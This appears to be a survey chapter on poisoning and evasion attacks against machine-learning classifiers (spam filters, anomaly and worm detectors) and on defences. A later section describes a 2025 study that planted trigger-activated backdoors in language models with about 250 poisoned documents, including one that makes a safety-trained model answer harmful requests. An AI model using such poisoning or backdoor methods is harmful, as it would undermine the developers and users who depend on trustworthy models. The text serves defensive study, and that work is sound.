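D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M) < ln((N + M)/N).

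Solving for M gives the minimum effort:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

With 1,000 initial points, an attacker needs at least 1,718 attack points to move the boundary by one radius, 6,389 to move it by two and 19,086 to move it by three. The number rises so steeply because the attacker's earlier points stay in the average, so each new point moves it less.

The attacker needs fewer points if he spreads them over more rounds of retraining. If the detector retrains only once, the centre moves by less than one radius however many points he sends, because they all have to lie within the original boundary. With two rounds, the same formula gives 3,000 points for a shift of one radius, and with ten rounds it gives 1,868. Barreno and colleagues point out that a slow attack is also harder to notice.

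The model assumes that no new normal data arrives after the start, so 1,718 attack points would make up 63% of the training set. In practice, fresh normal data would pull the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share a of the accepted points, and the others average out at the original centre, the centre stops moving after a/(1 − a) radii. With a 10% share, it moves 0.11 radii, and moving it a full radius would take half of all accepted points. This limit holds only while the detector accepts all the normal points. Once the detector starts rejecting those on the far side, they no longer pull the centre back.

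The model also assumes that the detector never discards old data. Many systems do discard it to follow changes in normal activity, which helps the attacker. When each new point replaces an average old one, the centre moves by R/N each time, so moving it three radii takes 3,000 points instead of 19,086. In other respects the model favours the attacker, who knows the detector's exact state and can place a point anywhere. In practice, some points may not correspond to any real packet or program. Barreno and colleagues present the detector as an illustration, not as a state-of-the-art method. They note that a smaller radius makes the detector more robust, since the attacker's progress depends on the radius, but also causes more false alarms.

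### Turning ordinary words into evidence of spam

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that users had downloaded more than 700,000 times, to make it block legitimate mail. A spammer benefits if the user gives up and switches the filter off. A company competing for a contract might also want to keep a rival's bid from reaching the customer.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

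score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

If "meeting" occurs in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones in the training set, its score is 0.1% ÷ (0.1% + 1%), or about 0.09, which is strong evidence of legitimate mail. An attacker who adds 101 spam messages containing the word raises its score to about 0.68. If those messages also contain a colleague's surname that had occurred in five legitimate messages and no spam, the surname's score rises from 0 to about 0.95. The scores of rare words therefore change most, and these words include the names and technical terms that Paul Graham expected to protect each user's mail from spammers.

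The filter moves a word's score towards a neutral value if the score is based on few messages. It then combines the scores of the most informative words, at most 150 of them, into a score for the message. It delivers messages that score up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam and labels the rest "unsure". Having many unsure labels is nearly as bad as having wrong ones, because users have to check those messages themselves.

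#### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put a whole dictionary into each message. Adding a word never lowers another word's contribution, so the attacker does best by including as many as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried both an English spelling dictionary with 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet posts. The lists shared about 61,000 words. The Usenet list worked better because it also contained slang and common misspellings.

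The researchers tested the attack on messages from a public collection of more than 92,000 emails. Most of the collection's legitimate mail came from the energy company Enron. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages containing the Usenet words, about 1% of the total, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A hypothetical attack containing every word that could appear in the victim's mail quickly made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

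The general limit would allow an error of about 1% at this level of corruption, so most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes learns, which lets a single message change the scores of 90,000 words. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that "1%" makes the attack look smaller than it was. When attack messages made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length, or on the number of distinct words the filter learns from one message, would make this version of the attack easy to stop. An attacker could respond with shorter messages, but would need more of them.

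#### The focused attack

If the attacker knows roughly what a particular email will say, he needs to include only its likely words in his spam. A bidder who wants to suppress a rival's offer would send spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. Templates make the rest of a formal bid easier to guess.

Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained SpamBayes on 5,000 other messages. They then added 300 attack messages, each containing the words the attacker had guessed. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets as "spam" or "unsure". When the attacker had good information, the attack kept the target out of the inbox about 90% of the time. In a second series, the attacker guessed half the words, and 100 attack messages caused the filter to misclassify the target 32% of the time.

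Partial knowledge is enough because the sharp rise in the scores of guessed words easily outweighs the slight fall in the scores of words the attacker missed. Those scores fall because the total number of spam messages has grown, so the missed words now occur in a smaller share of them.

### Testing a message before learning from it

One defence that Nelson and colleagues propose, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures whether a message makes the filter worse before admitting it to the training set.

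To test a new message, the program draws 20 messages at random from the mail it already has and trains a small filter on them. It draws another 50 messages and counts how many the filter gets wrong. It then adds the new message to the 20, trains again and counts the errors on the same 50. It repeats this with five different random draws and averages the change in errors. If the new message causes too many additional errors, the program leaves it out of the real training set.

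The training sets are small so that adding one message has a measurable effect, which it would hardly have among 10,000 messages. With only 21 messages in the set, even one ordinary spam message had a noticeable effect, making the filter recognise up to 4.4 fewer of the about 25 legitimate messages in each group of 50. Adding a dictionary attack message made it recognise at least 6.8 fewer, so any cut-off between these two numbers separated all the attack messages from the 120 ordinary ones.

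The result is preliminary, as Nelson and colleagues say, because the experiment was small and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 might narrow with more varied mail. Someone also has to ensure that the messages in the initial pool are clean. An attacker who knows about RONI could split the dictionary into many shorter messages so that each does less harm. RONI evaluates messages one at a time, so it could miss damage that becomes serious only when many of them are in the training set.

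RONI failed completely against the focused attack, which raises the scores of words that will appear in one future email, such as a rival bidder's name. The 50 test messages are older mail and mostly don't contain those words, so the filter classifies them about as well as before. To detect the attack, the defender would have to test the filter on an email like the target, but only the attacker knows which email that is.

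### Moving the thresholds after an attack

The other defence leaves the poisoned messages in the training data and tries to correct for their effect. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, but spam may still score higher. If the attack raises legitimate messages from around 0.1 to around 0.92, a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.9 blocks them, but a higher threshold could still separate them from spam that scores 0.99.

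Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on one half of the training set and used it to score the other half. For any possible threshold t, some spam scores below t and some legitimate mail scores above it. They calculated

g(t) = spam below t ÷ (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

and set the lower threshold where g was 5% and the upper one where it was 95%. In a second version they used 10% and 90%. A message between the two thresholds counts as unsure.

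With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam at any strength of the dictionary attack, and it labelled only a moderate share of it "unsure". But it also labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set. Users would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand, so a spammer who only wants people to see his advertisements would come close to succeeding.

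### Decoys for worm signatures

Programs that automatically generate signatures for computer worms face the same problem, and there is less time to notice it. Polygraph, one such system, searched suspicious network traffic for strings of bytes shared by different copies of a worm. A worm can vary most of its content, but the few bytes that exploit an error in the attacked program have to stay the same. Polygraph needed a way to collect suspicious traffic, such as decoy computers that receive no legitimate connections. Its designers expected this method to make mistakes, and reported that Polygraph could tolerate 80% irrelevant traffic.

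Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed that 50% irrelevant traffic was too much if the worm's author designed it. Their worm sends a harmless fake along with each copy of itself to the same computer. Both arrive from the same source at about the same time, so a decoy computer records both. A detector like PAYL also flags both, because the fake's byte frequencies match the worm's. Each copy and its fake share random strings that no other copy contains, but the fake lacks the bytes that exploit the error.

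Polygraph grouped similar traffic to separate worms from noise. At each step it merged the two groups whose common strings would cause the fewest false alarms on normal traffic. Two real copies of the worm share only the essential bytes, which may be few. A copy and its own decoy share more and longer strings, which are less likely to appear in normal traffic by chance. If each byte has a 1% chance of matching, four essential bytes match by accident once in 100 million cases, and ten random bytes shared with a decoy once in 10²⁰. Polygraph therefore paired each worm with its decoy and produced signatures that matched that copy but not the next one.

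Better labels would stop this attack. Some tools follow incoming data through a running program and raise an alarm only if the data takes control of it, so they would not label a harmless decoy as a worm. Perdisci and colleagues did not consider this a general solution because the tools mainly detected attacks on applications, not on the operating system, and had to run on the protected computers.

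Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, show that correct labels aren't enough either. In their "red herring" attack, every sample is a real worm. The author prepares a number of irrelevant strings, α, and puts each of them into each copy with probability p. Polygraph's simplest type of signature requires every string that all the collected samples contain. After s samples, about αpˢ irrelevant strings have appeared in every one, so they become part of the signature. A new copy escapes unless it happens to contain all of them, which gives an expected share of missed worms of

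1 − p^(αpˢ).

With 400 irrelevant strings, the formula gives these results:

| Samples collected | Worms missed, p = 0.9 | Worms missed, p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | 85% |
| 50 | 20% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 500 | 0% | 15% |

More samples eventually solve the problem, but the worm spreads while the defender collects them. Newsome and colleagues calculated that such attacks could let a worm reach 33% of vulnerable computers, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it after it had infected 0.5%. They assumed that the defender keeps adding new samples to the old ones. A system that started over with each batch might never find a usable signature.

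This type of signature is a list of features that must all be present, and Polygraph takes the list from the worm samples alone. Kearns and Li found the especially strict limit for this kind of learning. Slides for a 2008 paper, *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, also give lower bounds on how quickly any method that extracts byte patterns can find a correct signature when an attacker interferes.

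Attackers can also make worm detectors block normal traffic. In Chung and Mok's attack, as Nelson and colleagues describe it, the attacker first behaves suspiciously so that the Autograph system flags his computer, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests. Autograph creates a rule that blocks those requests, which cuts off real users.

### Cleaning the data and limiting its influence

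The simplest way to clean training data is to remove anything that looks like a known attack, as the developers of Anagram did. This can't catch an attack that nobody has described yet. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu and colleagues, 2008) proposed a method for anomaly detectors that doesn't need such descriptions. It divides the training traffic into short periods and trains a small model on each. The models then vote on every packet, and the program discards those that too many models classify as abnormal. An attack on one afternoon affects only that afternoon's model, so the others vote against it. The vote fails if the attacker keeps up the same traffic throughout the training period, because most of the models have learned to accept it. It can also discard rare but legitimate activity.

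A developer can also make the classifier less responsive to its data. Regularisation, which Barreno and colleagues recommend against every kind of poisoning in their taxonomy, adds a penalty for complicated or extreme rules:

total to minimise = errors on the training data + λ × complexity of the rule.

A larger λ gives the data less influence. The penalty can also encode an expert's prior belief about the right rule, so that the learner departs from that belief only when the data justify it.

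SpamBayes's pull towards a neutral score works in a similar way, but making it stronger also limits what the filter can learn. Suppose the developer made the pull as strong as 1,000 messages with a score of 0.5. The word "meeting" would then score 0.48 instead of 0.09 before the dictionary attack, and 0.52 instead of 0.68 after it. SpamBayes ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so the attack would no longer turn the word into evidence of spam, but the filter also couldn't use it as evidence of legitimate mail before the attack. Barreno and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a classifier that depends more on prior knowledge is harder to poison but slower to adapt.

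Stern, Mason and Shepherd suggested a more selective version in 2004. According to Virus Bulletin, they proposed trusting words less, and treating them as neutral, if an attacker could easily guess that they occur in the user's mail. The filter could still use unusual names and terms. This would weaken an attack that uses common words, but would help less against a focused attacker, who guesses the unusual ones.

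These measures don't show whether an attack has succeeded. For that, Barreno and colleagues propose a test set with known intrusions, variants of them and random points similar to them. If a retrained detector suddenly misses many of these, somebody may have corrupted its training data. The set would also need legitimate mail to reveal an attack like the one on SpamBayes. The whole set has to come from a source the attacker can't write to, and the developer must never add incoming data to it automatically. Like RONI, it reveals damage only to the kinds of input it contains, so a company expecting important bids could include a few mock bids from each competitor.

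The developer can also decide whose labels to trust. If a filter retrains on its own verdicts, anyone who can send mail can influence it, and its mistakes reinforce themselves. Labels from users are better if the users are genuine, but a spammer can open accounts at a large webmail service and report his own messages as legitimate. The provider can give less weight to reports from new accounts, or from accounts that often disagree with other users. Newsome and colleagues suggest training on malicious samples that do not come from a malicious source. Barreno and colleagues go further and conclude that the more data an adversary controls, the better it is to ignore any data he may have influenced.

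### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Claims from the 2000s that spammers were "poisoning" filters need careful reading. People in the anti-spam business often used the word for evasion, in which spammers add innocent words to a message to get it delivered. Many also had products to sell. Virus Bulletin's 2006 review notes that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian products, said that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said it had little effect.

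The attacks on training data in that review are all experiments. When Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam used for training and testing, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming, who wrote the review, instead sent large numbers of spam messages, each containing one invented word, to a filter that retrained on its own classifications. These messages inflated the spam count in the database, which made every real spam word appear less frequent. After 341,700 of them, the filter caught just under 97% of spam instead of 99.8%, which let through 101 more advertisements. Deleting rare words from the database, or not retraining automatically, would have defeated the attack.

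He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". The SpamBayes experiment two years later weakens the case that poisoning is impractical, since 101 messages did far more harm than his 341,700. However, that experiment was a simulation, and its attack messages were enormous.

Spammers changed filters' training data in practice, though mostly without meaning to. The slightly positive weights of random dictionary words in Lowd and Meek's filters were probably one result, and they worked against the spammers. Better evidence of deliberate attempts comes from a later period. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. This shows that attackers considered poisoning worth trying, but not how much spam got through as a result, since a provider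 that notices the reports can discount them.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The question of how much bad data a model can tolerate has become urgent again with large language models, which learn from text collected all over the web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the attacker really needs a fixed share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

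Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that only the trigger sets off. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how improbable the model's output became when they added the trigger to a prompt.

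The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The results were similar when the researchers trained existing models further. They taught a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

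This is consistent with Kearns and Li, whose limit would allow almost perfect accuracy at such tiny shares, because their limit concerns the average error on inputs drawn from the normal distribution. The trigger hardly ever occurs in that distribution, so a model can be almost perfect on average and still fail every time someone types the trigger. The focused attack on SpamBayes worked for the same reason, since a filter can misclassify one important email and keep an excellent overall error rate.

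The result also differs from the bound for the moving boundary, where doubling the clean data doubles the attacker's work because every clean point contributes to the same average and slows the centre's movement. By contrast, clean documents that don't contain the trigger give a language model no direct evidence about what should follow it. SpamBayes's formula has the same property. A surname that occurs in 100 attack messages and 5 legitimate ones scores about 0.95 in a collection of 10,000 messages, half spam and half legitimate. It would score the same in an evenly split collection of a million, as long as none of the additional messages contained the name.

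A developer therefore learns little from knowing that only a tiny share of the training data is suspect. The more text a developer collects, the more places an attacker has to put 250 documents. However, Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text. The developer also has the advantage of acting second, because the attacker must publish the documents before the developer chooses the training data.

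## Training classifiers to withstand altered inputs

A filter trained on clean data can be easy to fool because training gives the largest weights to the few words that best separate spam from legitimate mail. In the worked example, "pills" (2.4) and "free" (1.6) give the advertisement a score of 4.0. Misspelling "pills" lowers the score to 1.6, and adding "draft" (−1.8) lowers it to −0.2, so the message is delivered. If the same 4.0 came from four words with weights of 1.0, misspelling one of them and adding "draft" would lower the score only to 1.2.

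The same reasoning applies to good words. If no good word had a weight below −0.5, the spammer would need eight of them to offset a score of 4.0, instead of three. Several early defences therefore tried to spread a classifier's evidence over more features. This can reduce accuracy, because the filter has to rely more on weaker evidence. How much spreading the evidence helps depends on what the attacker can change.

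### Preparing for the worst deletion

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) train a classifier on the assumption that somebody will delete K features from every input, choosing the K whose removal does the most harm. Deleting a feature means setting it to zero, as when a spammer leaves out or misspells a word.

Their method modifies the support vector machine, a classifier trained to keep examples at a distance from the threshold. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and measure the score w·x from the threshold. An ordinary support vector machine charges each training message a loss of

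[1 − y(w·x)]₊,

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero only if the message lies on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. Globerson and Roweis replace this with the loss after the worst deletion,

[1 − y(w·x) + s]₊, where s is the sum of the K largest values of y·wⱼxⱼ.

Training then minimises ½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of these losses), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and C sets the balance between small weights and small losses. With K = 2, the advertisement that scores 2.4 + 1.6 falls to 0 and has a loss of 1. The advertisement scored with four weights of 1.0 falls to 2.0 and has no loss, so training favours filters that spread their weight across more features.

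The formula also covers legitimate messages, so a filter trained this way cannot depend on "draft" alone to recognise a colleague's note. That should limit how much a spammer gains by adding "draft". But the method only allows features to disappear, so it does not directly account for added words.

The worst deletion and the weights depend on each other. Globerson and Roweis rewrite the problem as a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. The program's size grows with the number of messages multiplied by the number of features, and they considered it feasible to handle about a thousand of each. The Hotmail filters, with 500,000 messages and 290,000 features, would have needed roughly 145 billion variables.

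In one test, the classifier had to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits that a support vector machine often confused, such as 4 and 9. Globerson and Roweis trained it on 50 images of each digit and set as many as 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image to zero. As they removed more pixels, its error rate rose less than that of the ordinary support vector machine.

They also trained spam filters on only 50 messages at a time. On a public collection described by 57 features, the new filter made fewer errors than the support vector machine even with nothing deleted. On one researcher's own mail, described by 185 words, it did better with up to 20 words deleted. With more words deleted, both filters did no better than one that always gives the more common answer.

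These tests were easier than a real attack in two ways. The researchers deleted features at random, although they had designed the method for an opponent who picks the most damaging ones. They also chose K separately for each level of damage, using held-out examples missing the same number of features, whereas a developer has to choose K before knowing what the attacker will do. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy a filter prepared for many deletions would lose on ordinary mail.

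### Penalising large weights

A simpler way to spread the evidence is to penalise large weights during training. The stricter penalty that Lowd and Meek tried on their maximum entropy filter came from a Gaussian prior, an initial assumption that each weight is probably close to zero. It adds to the quantity that training minimises a penalty of

(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) / 2σ².

The variance σ² expresses how far from zero the developer expects weights to lie. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 made the penalty ten times as strong. This raised the number of added words by 60% to 100%, to about 32–40 instead of 20 for First-N and about 14–18 instead of 9 for Best-N. The number of queries also rose, but at most tripled.

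Lowd and Meek reran both attacks on the new filter, so these results apply to an attacker who responds to the change. They do not report how much accuracy the filter loses on ordinary mail at this setting.

Developers can penalise weights in other ways besides squaring them. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports, from work on spam and malicious PDF files, that choosing a penalty to suit the kind of attack can make a linear classifier much more secure. If a spammer can change at most B words, the score can fall by at most B times the largest weight, so the developer should penalise the largest weight. If an attacker can change every feature slightly, as with the pixels of a picture, the possible fall depends on the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so the developer should penalise that sum.

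If an attacker can make many tiny changes, the developer should penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values. This tends to push many weights to exactly zero, leaving the evidence in fewer features. Spreading the evidence across many features is therefore good protection against a few large changes, but not necessarily against many tiny ones.

A developer can also even out the weights by rescaling the features before training. If the filter records the presence of "pills" as 0.5 instead of 1, the word needs a weight of 4.8 to contribute 2.4 to the score, and a penalty on squared weights is four times as large for that word. Training therefore tends to shift some of the weight to other features. Kolcz and Teo (2009) studied this kind of defence in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. More even weights force the attacker to change more features, and the defence assumes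 that each additional change makes the attack harder.

Averaging several classifiers may have a similar effect. If each is trained on a random half of the words, about half of the classifiers are trained without "pills" and have to recognise the advertisement by its other words.

### Judging a message by its worst part

All these methods still add up one score for the whole message, so enough good words can outweigh any amount of spam. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, instead split the message into parts and block it if any part looks like spam. This approach, multiple instance learning, originated in drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and counts as active if at least one of them binds to the target.

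Their filter calculates a probability of spam for each part with logistic regression and combines the results as

P(message is legitimate) = P(part 1 is legitimate) × … × P(part n is legitimate).

In the worked example, adding "draft", "meeting" and "regards" lowers the advertisement's score to −0.3, a 43% probability of spam. If the filter puts "pills" and "free" in one part and the three good words in another, the first part scores 4.0, a 98% probability of spam. The good words can't lower the first part's score, so the whole message also has about a 98% probability of being spam.

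The same weights would cause trouble with the colleague's note containing "free" and "draft". On its own, "free" scores 1.6, so the filter would give the note about an 86% probability of being spam. Multiple instance learning has to fit new weights to the split messages, and good words can no longer offset suspicious ones as much as before.

Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting a message:

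- **By position:** the top half of the message forms one part and the bottom half the other.
- **By word:** the filter sorts words into spammy, neutral and good ones according to how often they occur in spam and legitimate training mail.
- **By projection:** the filter calculates how far the message points in the direction of typical spam and of typical legitimate mail, and uses each result as a part.
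- **By subtraction:** the filter subtracts the average spam message to get one part and the average legitimate message to get the other.

The researchers sorted 36,674 messages from a public 2006 collection by date into 11 sets. They trained each filter on one set, using 500 features, and had it classify the next. The simulated spammer added up to 500 words from a list of 1,000 good words to half of the spam. Only about 10% of the added words were among the filters' features. The researchers set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

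In a harsher test, the attacker knew the training data and the features, and added every good word that the filter used to all of the spam. The table gives the share of spam caught:

| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half the spam | All of the filter's good words added to all spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% | 3.4% |
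| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |
| Split by subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% | 34.8% |
| Split by projection | 93.8% | 60.7% | 46.6% |
| Split by position | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Split by word | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |

Half of the spam was unaltered, so the figures in the middle column are better than they would be for altered spam alone. If naive Bayes still caught nearly all of the unaltered messages, it missed almost every message with added words. On the same assumption, the filter that split messages by word caught nearly nine in ten of the altered messages.

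Without an attack, this filter missed 3.7% of spam, more than double the 1.4% that logistic regression missed. Against the attacker with full knowledge, more than a fifth of the messages the filter blocked were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters effectively defeated in that test, although they thought such complete knowledge unrealistic.

They also tested whether good words were worth using. A filter that kept only the spammy part of each message was immune to added words, but it never caught more than 75.7% of the spam. Logistic regression trained only on spammy words caught at most 72.3%. Good words evidently help a filter interpret the suspicious ones, so ignoring them protects the filter but makes it considerably less accurate.

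A spammer who knows that a filter splits messages by position can weaken it by mixing good words into both halves. Jorgensen and colleagues tested this by inserting three good words before and after every six words of the message. With the same 500 added words, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. A long enough block of good words at the end also works, because it extends into the top half after the split. The other three methods ignore word order, so mixing the words made no difference to them. In a later chapter, *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters with Instance Differentiation*, Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge require that the splitting method not give attackers a new loophole.

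### Choosing between classifiers at random

A filter could also choose at random between two classifiers for each message, so that the attacker can't be sure which one he has to fool. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, first explain why a single classifier is hard to keep secret. If a developer can efficiently train some kind of classifier on labelled mail, an attacker can use the same method to copy it, with the filter's decisions as labels. The attacker's task may even be easier, because some classifier of that kind fits those decisions perfectly.

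With two classifiers, the attacker sees a mixture of verdicts. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which they disagree, and let p be the probability that the filter uses the first. The best copy then differs from the filter's verdicts on a share

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

of inputs, which is largest when p is one half. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs, the copy is wrong 5% of the time.

Vorobeychik and Li recommend choosing between the two classifiers with equal probability to defend against a targeted attack, in which the attacker looks for one input that fools a particular classifier. The attack always succeeds if the filter uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if it uses the other. Its success rate is therefore 1 − Δ/2, or 95% in the example.

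The benefit is small because good classifiers seldom disagree. If two classifiers each misclassify 5% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10%. Less accurate classifiers would disagree more and so protect better against this attack, but they would make more mistakes on ordinary mail. Choosing evenly between classifiers with error rates of 2% and 6% gives an average error rate of 4%, twice that of the better one.

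The developer should usually use the more accurate classifier against an indiscriminate attack, which affects a broad range of inputs. Vorobeychik and Li place most spam closer to this kind of attack and personalised phishing closer to a targeted one. Spammers also benefit from mass mailing, because a disguise that fools only one of two classifiers still gets about half of its copies delivered, which may be enough to make a campaign profitable.

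Their experiments on the Enron emails measured how accurately an attacker could copy the filter, but did not test whether disguised messages could get past it. Choosing at random between two classifiers, each given half of the features, made copying harder. The advantage faded when the developer trained on more mail, because the two classifiers became more alike.

### Training on altered examples

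A developer who knows how spammers disguise their messages can include disguised spam, labeled as spam, in the training data. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, Webb and colleagues did this in 2005 with a collection of about a million messages. Four filters were up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail but only 50% to 75% accurate on spam mixed with passages from legitimate messages. Training on equal amounts of ordinary and mixed messages improved their accuracy on the mixed ones.

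Jorgensen and colleagues added ten good words to half of the training spam and then repeated their attack with 500 words. Logistic regression caught about 75% of the spam, up from 57%, and naive Bayes caught about 66%, up from 50%. The filter that split messages by word dropped slightly, to about 88%, but still caught the most. Once the training spam contained 30 good words per message, adding good words to new spam made the filters more likely to catch it.

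The simulated spammer drew his words from the same list in training and in the attack, but a real spammer could switch to words the developer had not included. The adversary-aware naive Bayes filter has the same main weakness, since it prepares for one round of disguises and fails if the spammer responds to it.

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, try to solve this by preparing the filter for disguises aimed at the filter itself. They consider features that are either present or absent, and minimise

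loss on legitimate mail + loss on spam after the best disguise + penalty on the weights.

The attacker's best disguise for a message depends on the filter's weights, so it changes whenever they do. The attacker knows the classifier and its scores. In one version, he makes the change that takes the least effort and still gets his message delivered, but leaves the message alone if that effort exceeds a set limit. In another, he weighs the effort of each change against how legitimate the message then looks. Li and Vorobeychik also allow for easy substitutions, such as replacing a word with a synonym, which removes one feature and adds another.

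A mixed-integer program solves the problem exactly for linear filters, but it works only with dozens of features. Repeated retraining handles thousands of features and works with any learning algorithm. This method trains a filter, finds the best disguise for every spam message against it, adds the disguised copies to the training data and trains again. It stops when it finds no new disguises, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the experiments.

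In the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, "draft" became useful again because each new model trained only on the latest round of mail. Here the earlier disguises stay in the training data, so the filter keeps training on spam containing "draft" after the simulated spammer switches to other words.

Keeping the added copies also makes it possible to guarantee a limit on the filter's loss under attack. When the program stops, the training data already contain the best disguise of every spam message against the final filter. The filter's total loss on these data includes its loss on all those disguises, and the other losses in the total can't be negative, so its loss under attack can't exceed the total. Training keeps this total low, though the actual loss under attack may be much lower still. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer later removes some of the added copies to restore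 the original balance of spam and legitimate mail.

The guarantee applies to the training messages and the kind of attacker the developer had in mind. It also assumes that the program finds the best disguise each time, which is NP-hard in many versions of the problem. Li and Vorobeychik use an approximate search that changes one feature at a time and restarts from random points. A few restarts were usually enough in their tests, but a real attacker might still find a disguise the search missed.

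They tested their methods on three email collections and on handwritten digits. When the attacker tried to evade the finished filter within his budget, the exact method did much better than a support vector machine, including one with a penalty on its largest weight. Repeated retraining did nearly as well. It also worked when the attacker behaved somewhat differently from the one assumed in training, and it did not appear to reduce accuracy much when there was no attack.

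The 2025 NIST taxonomy lists training on adversarial examples among the few defences that have proved resilient for classifiers in general. It also reports that this training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and requires much more computation.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Lowd and Meek's second search for good words was adaptive, as was the mixing of words used against the split by position, but Globerson and Roweis's random deletions were not.

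A fixed attack can make a defence look strong for reasons unrelated to its design. Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a filter that builds one compression model from spam and one from legitimate mail, then assigns each message to the class whose model compresses it better. On unprocessed messages, added words seemed to harm it much less than they harmed naive Bayes, the support vector machine and logistic regression. But by default the filter read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and the simulated spammer always put the good words at the end. With 500 words added, the filter caught 70% of the spam when it read 5,000 bytes and 63% when it read 10,000. A spammer who knew about the default limit could have put the good words first.

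Defences that choose randomly between classifiers have had a similar history. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that classifiers built this way with existing methods proved more vulnerable than their developers had claimed. The NIST taxonomy describes this as a general pattern, since many published defences later failed against stronger attacks.

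The split by word, which did best against added words, would need a test of this kind too. Jorgensen and colleagues deliberately left disguised spellings out of their study, but a spammer who knows that adding good words no longer helps would disguise the suspicious ones instead. Misspelling "pills" leaves "free" as the only suspicious word in the spammy part of the advertisement, and the filter cannot block a message for that word alone without also blocking the colleague's note.

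## Updating a classifier after a weakness is found

A developer cannot train a filter on every disguise in advance, so one eventually gets through and the filter has to change. Lowd and Meek call frequent retraining the only remedy they know against good word attacks. Fawcett likewise suggests speeding up the deployment cycle so that developers can respond sooner to spammers. Fitting the new weights is often quicker than finding out what went wrong, getting labelled examples or checking the new version for side effects.

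### From the first missed message to a new version

Suppose spammers discover the disguise "p1lls, free, draft", which the filter in the worked example delivers with a score of −0.2. The filter counts these messages as legitimate, so the developer can't spot the errors from its records. The developer has to learn of them from users' reports, from people who check a random sample of delivered mail, or from spam traps, which are addresses set up only to attract spam. Mail sent to a trap is almost certainly spam, so it needs little labelling, but traps mainly catch mass mailings.

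Software can also raise an alarm when the inputs start to look different. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests two such methods. One groups similar samples, and the other learns a boundary around known data. The aim is to retrain only after an alarm, and so less often than on a fixed schedule. But inputs can change without making the classifier wrong, and spam padded with everyday words may not look unusual.

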